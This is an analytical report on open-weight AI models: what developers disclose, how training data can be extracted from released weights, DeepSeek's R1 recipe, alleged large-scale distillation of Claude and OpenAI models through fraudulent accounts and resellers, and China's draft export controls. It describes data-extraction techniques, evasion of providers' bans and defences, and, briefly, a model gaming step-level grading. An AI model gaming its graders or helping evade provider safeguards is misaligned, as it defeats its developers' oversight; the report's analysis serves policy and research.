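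When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published more than most developers do. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights of R1 and of an experimental version, R1-Zero, along with six smaller models distilled from R1 and code for running them. The licence let anyone use, modify and redistribute the files. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that DeepSeek had restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3, a month earlier.

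Developers usually leave out the training text and the rules they used to filter it. They also leave out the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts many problems, programs or models (the graders) score its answers, and the training software strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Most releases also lack the training code and any record of failed runs.

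Companies that release weights to attract users still have a commercial reason to withhold the training data, which would mainly help competitors. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers often improve particular skills in a model with small, carefully chosen datasets, and that these datasets are a competitive asset.

### The open-source definition

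The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to its *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, the new definition was meant to set clear standards for the many models that claimed to be "open". It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to publish all of the data itself.

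The leading developers don't meet even that compromise. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the data recipe that the definition asks for. The ten criteria Mozilla lists beside this result come from the older software definition, which doesn't mention training data, so the finding makes sense only against the 2024 definition. Full disclosure is possible, as Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

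Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences that the Open Source Initiative approves, according to the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But a licence governs what people may do with the files they receive, and doesn't give them files that the developer never published.

### Three releases compared

DeepSeek expanded its R1 report for the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September 2025. The expanded report is unusually detailed about the later stages of training, with counts for each kind of data, worked examples, settings, costs and failures. It is much vaguer about pre-training. DeepSeek writes that the base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, but doesn't list the sources. The company also promises to release the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, but the text has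 only "xxx" where the address should be. *Nature*'s reviewers received the data as an attachment.

Meta published a technical report on Llama 3, along with the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. But *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders don't know what data Meta used to teach the model to follow instructions.

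OLMo 2, from the American non-profit institute Ai2, is close to fully open. Ai2 published 22.4 terabytes of pre-training text, another 5.14 terabytes of higher-quality text for a middle stage, and all the data for the later stages, along with code that lets others repeat the training.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Published | Published | Published |
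| Pre-training text | Described briefly | Not published | Published |
| Data for later training stages | Described in detail, with samples | Not published | Published, about 1.35 million examples |

Researchers who study what weights reveal depend on models like OLMo 2, whose training data is public, because they need the original data to check whether they have recovered it.

### Recovering data from the weights

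Anyone can easily count a released model's weights and inspect its architecture, then estimate what it cost to train and run. Eleven days after R1 came out, Epoch AI published an analysis of its architecture, training cost and pricing.

The pre-training text is far harder to recover because there is so much of it. Morris and colleagues note that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which is too small to memorise all its pre-training text. A model can easily memorise a fine-tuning set, which may take up less than one gigabyte. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active weight in open-weight models had risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022. R1's base model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, was trained on about 400 tokens for each active weight.

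Morris and colleagues therefore tried to approximate only the fine-tuning data. They start with the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and subtract one set from the other to find the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. They then take a pool of public text and let the fine-tuned model label it. For each document, they calculate how training on it would push the original weights. Finally, they choose documents one at a time so that the combined push lines up with the direction the weights actually moved. If g(x) is the push from document x, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, they want the set of documents B that maximises

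Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀), summed over every x in B.

The product is large when the two directions are similar. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers use only the model's last layer and compress the results.

In one set of tests, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, to sort texts into categories. Their method then picked 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the real training data. They trained a fresh copy of the model on those passages and compared it with a copy trained on randomly chosen passages and with the original fine-tuned model. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

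| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

The method closed about two-thirds of the gap on news but only about a third on film reviews. On general text, it brought a Llama model with three billion weights most of the way to the original's performance. But on a smaller Llama model, choosing the most predictable documents in the pool worked almost as well.

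The selected passages are substitutes for the real data, and in the Llama tests they were hardly more similar to the real training set than random passages were. The method needs both sets of weights, and Morris and colleagues tried it only on small models, with texts of at most 64 tokens. It worked better the more of the real training data they mixed into the pool, so a developer that fine-tuned on public data may be more exposed than one that wrote its own data.

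Barbero and colleagues prompted a model to reproduce its own training data. When developers train a model to hold a conversation, they wrap each message in special markers that show whose turn it is, and these markers usually first appear in fine-tuning. The researchers reasoned that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn would generate the kind of question it was trained on at that stage. Anyone running open weights can try this, because they control exactly what text goes into the model.

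The researchers generated a million samples in this way from a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, and searched Ai2's published fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. They compared texts by meaning, using a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. One generated multiple-choice arithmetic problem had the same question and worked solution as a real one but different wrong answers. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but only 0.699 on a letter-by-letter comparison, too low to count as memorised. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter methods miss at least nine-tenths of the training data a model reveals.

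The extracted data was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues trained one smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and another on the real data. The model trained on extracted data scored 78.5 per cent on school-level word problems, against 73.8 for the other, and the two were nearly level on a broad test of knowledge. It did worse on harder mathematics (17.1 per cent against 20.8) and much worse at following precise instructions (50.3 against 66.2). Some of its performance may be due to Google's Gemini 2.5, which the researchers used to clean the extracted data before training.

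Researchers expected reinforcement learning to leave less of a trace, because it rewards good answers and doesn't train the model to repeat the questions. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model whose developers published its data, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The researchers also trained a model with seven billion weights on 57,000 questions and had it generate 100,000 new ones. They filtered these and used 57,000 of them to train a fresh copy, which did about as well as the first model on four mathematics tests.

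If a model's training data is secret, an outsider would get the same kind of output but couldn't tell which questions really came from that data. This matters less to a competitor who only wants good training material than to someone who wants to know what the data contains. Models also reproduce some examples far more readily than others, especially when similar text appeared earlier in training. The method recovers questions and answers, but not the grader, the training settings or the order of the stages. It doesn't work directly on closed models, because their operators add the markers themselves, though Barbero and colleagues think a determined user might find a way to imitate the markers.

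Researchers are also testing whether AI can read training history directly from the weights. An experiment in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) gives a model the middle layers of a small network and asks it to name, without running the network, the language or kind of text the network learned from. The network has about seven million weights, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as R1, so even a correct answer would be weak evidence that AI could do the same for a frontier model.

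### What R1's recipe taught rivals

The most useful part of R1's report was its explanation of how to train a model to reason. The usual approach was to show a model many worked solutions written by people. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

At each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format. The software then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

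Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far one step can change the model. DeepSeek's researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO.

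Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read.

DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by alternating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning:

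1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Apply reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Generate many solutions, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly a quarter have nothing to do with reasoning.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, adding graders trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

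The report lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles among the reinforcement-learning tasks. DeepSeek estimated that this work cost $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes training the base model and earlier trials on a smaller one, so a rival starting from nothing would have to spend far more.

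DeepSeek also published its failures. Reinforcement learning meaningfully improved results on the competition problems only in models with 32 billion weights or more, not in those with 7 billion or 16 billion. Grading each step of the reasoning let the model raise its score without reasoning better. A search method borrowed from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo got stuck, because there are far more ways to continue a text than a game. Each of these results could save a competitor weeks of computing.

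Other researchers quickly built on the recipe. By the end of March 2025, one team had used similar reinforcement learning to produce Open-Reasoner-Zero, and another had published a critical study of DeepSeek's method that proposed a modified version of GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero used an older algorithm, which DeepSeek had found could nearly match GRPO when carefully tuned. The exact algorithm therefore probably mattered less to rivals than the evidence that simple rewards and a strong base model were enough. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and later updated, describes R1's training stages in order and explains why each one comes where it does.

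For many developers, though, the weights were more useful than the recipe. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a model with 32 billion weights, that model did much worse on every test than a similar one the company had trained on R1's outputs.

### Knowing that something is possible

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it said that the model's training involved reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. The release still showed rivals that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

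A company that tried reinforcement learning only on the two smallest models, where DeepSeek failed, could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work. If it knew that a competitor had succeeded, it would have had a reason to try again with a larger model.

The timing of DeepSeek's own work is unclear. In the expanded report, the researchers describe an experiment on a mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 came out. They chose that model to make sure it hadn't learned from reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it beat ordinary models, so the method does not depend on copied reasoning. But the report doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's release or only used a model from that time. If DeepSeek did run it that early, the company did not first learn from o1 that the approach could work.

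DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that some of the web pages they collected for pre-training contained answers from OpenAI's models, though they say they didn't include such text on purpose. A company can therefore keep its method secret while some of its models' answers enter a rival's training data through the open web.

### What a state project could still hide

A state project that publishes nothing can keep its whole training recipe secret, as long as its staff don't leak it. If its weights are released or stolen, it can still hide some parts of the recipe much better than others.

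Fine-tuning data is the hardest part of a model's training to keep secret. Barbero and colleagues recovered useful versions of instruction data and reinforcement-learning questions from small models, and larger models can memorise more. An agency that fine-tuned a model on secret documents would have to assume that anyone with the weights could extract some of the documents.

Released weights reveal less about the pre-training mixture. No published method recovers anything close to the full text from the weights, and the filtering rules are even harder to infer. A rival could estimate what kinds of text the developer used by testing what the model knows, but it wouldn't learn what the developer tried and rejected.

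Graders, which score a model's answers during training, could be the most valuable secret. Mathematics answers are easy to check, so hiding a grader for them would protect little. DeepSeek's researchers found no reliable way to score open-ended work such as writing, and they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. A project that solved either problem could reuse the solution on later models. Anyone with the weights could tell that a model had improved, but not how the project had scored its answers.

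Failed training runs leave almost no trace in the final weights, so a state can keep them secret even after the weights leak. This secrecy delays rivals more than it stops them from matching the capability. A rival that knows the goal is reachable can repeat the search, but it will have to spend time and resources on its own failed runs.

Morris and colleagues' method also gives a state a reason to be careful about which model it fine-tunes. It compares the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so a developer can defeat it by keeping the earlier version private. A government that fine-tunes a public model can't do that. If its fine-tuned weights leaked, a rival could subtract the public ones and see exactly what the government's training had changed.

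## Would open-weight models keep improving if the frontier were closed off?

Open-weight models would probably keep improving if a government took the best closed models off the market, but more slowly. Open-weight developers can learn a great deal from using a closed model even if they can't recover its training recipe, so without access they would lose both a source of training data and a product to imitate. The argument that secrecy is pointless assumes that publicly available models will keep improving whatever a secret project does. That assumption is fairly safe if companies continue to sell their best models alongside the project, but much less safe if a government withdraws them.

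### What closed models teach their rivals

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies don't show outsiders those probabilities, so a rival has to train on the closed model's text output. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a company with permission to distil a model can also use the model's internal activity.

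Text alone is still useful at several stages of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can ask the stronger model to write new training examples, explain its reasoning step by step, or correct errors in existing data. The developer can also have the stronger model grade its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. A short program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works after translation into another programming language. A closed developer may keep its graders secret and still sell access to a model that does much the same job.

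Rivals can also copy what they see without training on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and it may have needed half as much computing. Several companies also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

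Epoch AI compares the effect of such a release to that of the first four-minute mile, because once one developer has done something, others put serious effort into doing it too. A secret project would withhold the model's answers from other developers, and it would also withhold that encouragement, at least until somebody noticed what the model could do.

### The allegations

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, which spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each one Anthropic banned.

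Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still training the model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

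By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. The table shows how many exchanges with Claude Anthropic attributes to five of them and to MiniMax. The figures come from its February account and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
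| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |

Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers and kept the exchanges as training material.

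Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). But he also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported.

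In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies traced DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024.

On 30 September, OpenAI said that people linked to Moonshot had helped run a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, the campaign began on 1 July and peaked at 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. The peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched K3.

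### The denials

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the charges had no evidence or legal basis and came from a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that some already lead the world, which it credited to years of basic research. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that the ministry both rejects the accusation and defends distillation as a normal practice in both countries.

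Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some researchers outside China also doubted the charge, citing the lack of evidence and the model's technical innovations. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance only by learning from American ones. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

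The timing partly supports the ministry's argument about K3. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about eighteen days when Moonshot launched K3, three in June and fifteen in July. Fable's answers could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but they can't explain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, whose pre-training must have begun much earlier. In its September account, Anthropic also describes the Chinese campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. Z.ai is the only developer it describes trying to use Fable.

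Speed doesn't clear Moonshot altogether, because MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared developer can start collecting answers from a new model within a day. Moonshot could also have learned from older models for months. The matter is hard to settle mainly because outsiders can't examine the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the server logs, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports chip controls, which it believes distillation undermines. The closest thing to independent support is a paper described in The Stack's *Stolen valor*, whose eight authors suggest that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain the hidden reasoning of American models. The paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

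The number, detail and agreement of the accusations make large-scale distillation likely. They don't show how much it improved the resulting models.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Epoch AI tried to estimate this by asking how much computing power distillation can replace, but its evidence is patchy. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. On graduate-level science questions, the distilled models matched models that had needed several times more pre-training, and on a mathematics test they matched models that had needed at least hundreds of times more. Savings on a single test can mislead, so Epoch AI also looked for models that did well across many. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only part of its training, so a factor of six is the most that distillation could have saved. OpenAI's "mini" models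 probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. By this estimate, distillation narrows a gap of that size but does not close it.

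Smaller students are also less capable. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions, while the student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Distilled models may look better on benchmarks than they are in general use, and they tend to be weak at recalling facts.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, thinks distillation contributes less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 was only 20 billion tokens. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, and he doesn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' later-stage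 training.

One of his reasons is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to generate the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. A closed model can set the problems and grade the results, but the student model's developer still has to run the training on its own chips. Lambert also notes that simply adding a teacher's answers can make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem.

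Lambert was writing about the February figures, and the later ones are much larger. At his assumed length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10 to 26 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train R1's base model. Many of the exchanges may have been short or repetitive, and Alibaba may have discarded some. But a developer with that much material could use it for far more than final refinements.

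CNAS makes the strongest case that distillation matters. The February volumes were many times larger than R1's fine-tuning set, and CNAS argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It also notes that China has few firms selling the kind of expert-written data and training tasks that American developers buy, so Chinese developers may rely on American models instead. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it published no figures.

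CNAS admits that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming, which may be easy to distil, but the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had put most of their effort into useful skills.

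### What happened when Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic's restrictions offer a rough test of what open developers do when they can't distil a particular model. It says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never sold to the public. It also says that Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, tried to distil Fable's hacking ability and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then switched to another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. If this is right, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight hacking model, got some of its skill from American models that anyone could buy.

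In October Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. One of these models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 64 days after Anthropic released it. Nobody has published evidence for the Astra claim.

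Anthropic's defences therefore had no visible effect on the public floor. Moonshot may not have needed Claude, may have already collected enough from it, or may have found an equally good model to learn from elsewhere. If it found another model, closing off the frontier would work only if every leading company did it at about the same time. Epoch AI finds a longer lag, of six to seven months, in hacking, the skill companies guard most closely. This weakly suggests that restrictions matter, but hacking may also be harder to learn for other reasons.

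### Progress without a teacher

Open developers would still have their own researchers and the research that others publish, including recipes such as R1's. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO and a method that reduces the memory a model needs while running. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips encourages such work, since a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

It argues that this is probably not enough to outpace richer companies. New ideas need testing at scale, and AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. The Transformer (the design behind modern language models), the discovery that bigger training runs bring predictable gains, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. The richer companies also pay more. An early-career researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek,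 and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for prices in China. A secret American project that could employ only people with security clearances might push some researchers toward companies like DeepSeek.

Copying other companies' ideas saves less work than it seems to. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they must be working out a good deal for themselves. Even a developer that knew exactly how a new closed model worked might need three months to train its own version. American companies can also learn from open developers by reading their papers and studying their models.

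Under secrecy, published methods would remain available, and researchers would still change jobs and talk to one another. But open developers would find it harder to choose among many plausible ideas without seeing which ones had worked for a better-funded rival.

### The limit set by chips

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much. R1 still came close to o1 on some benchmarks, which shows that efficiency can make up for much of a gap in computing.

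The developers' total supply of chips is a tighter limit than the size of any one run. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites Bloomberg's report that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips under an agreement with Alibaba, and that these make up a substantial part of the capacity behind its Kimi models. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 30 per cent of that, all 20,000 would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's guess for o1, a 2024 model. Moonshot also needs chips for experiments and customers, so a run on that supply would be smaller or take longer.

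Moonshot may have other chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that Kratsios accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors, and that the Commerce Department is formally investigating Chinese companies' access to American chips. Developers can also rent chips abroad or wait for Chinese manufacturers to improve. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing is unlikely to narrow much before about 2028 or 2029 and may widen, because American companies are building very large data centres. It tentatively attributes the steady lag of recent years to a fairly constant gap in total computing.

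Losing closed models would also make the chip shortage worse. When a developer asks Claude to write or grade training examples, the work runs on Anthropic's service, freeing the developer's own chips for other work. Lambert thinks a Chinese company can get around a ban on using a model far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. Without closed models, the company would have to generate the examples itself, with a weaker model.

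### How the lag might change

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of distillation's contribution. Suppose every closed model released from today on stays secret, and the secret frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Open-weight models start 8 points behind. They can still learn from the closed models already on sale, so they improve at their usual speed until they reach the level of the best of those, which takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 of a year). After that they lose a share *d* of their speed. After *t* years, the margin is

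8 + 14*d*(*t* − 8/14) points.

The table converts each margin into the time the frontier takes to cover it.

| Share of progress that depended on new closed models | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points (7 months) | 8 points (7 months) |
| A quarter | 9.5 points (8 months) | 13 points (11 months) |
| Half | 11 points (9 months) | 18 points (15 months) |
| All | 14 points (12 months) | 28 points (24 months) |

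On these assumptions, a government that closed off the frontier would gain nothing in the first seven months. After two years, the result would depend on how much open developers rely on distillation and imitation. If they hardly relied on them, the margin would be the same as now and secrecy would have achieved nothing. If they relied on them completely, the margin would be larger than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

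Epoch AI's estimate suggests that open developers might instead fall back once and then keep pace. If distillation triples what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing, losing it would be like losing two-thirds of their chips. If the computing needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, the rate RAND's researchers give, better methods would make up the loss in about thirteen months, or sooner if developers also bought chips. The lag could then rise from seven months to as much as twenty. On Lambert's view, the change would be much smaller.

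The range is wide because it is unclear how much distillation contributes. A lag of about a year after two years of closure seems a reasonable middle guess, since developers would still have their own research and could distil one another's models. This guess assumes that the secret project keeps up its present pace without customers or outside researchers, and that successful developers continue to publish their models. As of April 2026, Alibaba had kept its best models closed for almost two years while publishing most of the others, but Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after seeing DeepSeek-R1 succeed.

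## Can governments stop near-frontier weights from being published?

A developer that matches the frontier raises the level of openly available capability only if it publishes the weights. A government can forbid that, at least for companies within its reach. By early December 2026, neither the US nor China had announced a ban on publishing near-frontier weights, but China had drafted rules that could become one.

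### Weights already published and weights still to come

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint is just before publication, when the weights are still on one company's servers and officials know whom to contact. After publication, other people may even have a legal right to share the weights. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it.

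A government wouldn't know who had copies either. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare column, describes a November congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August, 60 per cent of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The report warns that such figures could "drastically understate" real use, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no billing record.

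Future releases are easier to stop because few companies can train near-frontier models. Training one takes thousands of chips and a large staff, which a company can't easily hide from its own government. Moonshot and Z.ai, which published the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are both Chinese, and so are DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. The Chinese government could therefore affect most of the world's supply of these models.

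### China's draft of 16 October

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a milder measure, which would add 40 entries, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For most large models, the proposal would require a licence to export the weights, important intermediate versions of the model, the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explain that a model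 needs to meet only one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Size | 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Ranking | Global top ten when exported | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking body |

The Biden administration used the same compute threshold in a 2023 executive order and in its later export rule. Chinese developers are short of chips, so the threshold does not yet cover any models.

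The size test exists partly because many Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × active weights × training tokens. For R1's base model, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is one of the four models over the size limit, and its name indicates 2.4 trillion weights with 95 billion active. Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twelve times as many as DeepSeek used.

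A developer can also avoid the size test by building a slightly smaller model. None of DeepSeek's or Z.ai's models had more than two trillion weights in October, although ChinaTalk expects their next releases will. So the two numerical tests would not have covered Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's study.

The remaining test, based on rankings, gives officials the most discretion. A model qualifies if a major testing organisation or large industry platform places it in the world's top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives. Rankings often differ, and a place on one narrow list might be enough to qualify. A cheap, popular model could qualify on requests alone. The draft also has separate entries for hacking tools, which would require licences for some AI systems that find software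 flaws and ban the export of some that write malicious code.

### The exemption and the registration rule

China's draft technology export catalogue doesn't cover technology that a company has already released as open source or described in a published paper. First publication of a covered model still counts as an export, but the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry says a company could basically export as soon as it filed, according to answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) cautions that companies can't rely on this promise until the ministries issue the final catalogue and its procedures.

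The ministry doesn't count use of a model through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model), an app or a website as a technology export. A company that kept its weights private would therefore need no licence to serve foreigners, while one that published them would have to file. Approval is automatic, so this would give closed models only a small advantage.

The registration rule took effect immediately and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of it. JT&N lists the licensing of model weights as an example. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that the exporter has to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.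 These requirements do not fit a free public download well. ChinaTalk points out that the form also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open-source releases. It found no interim registration system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

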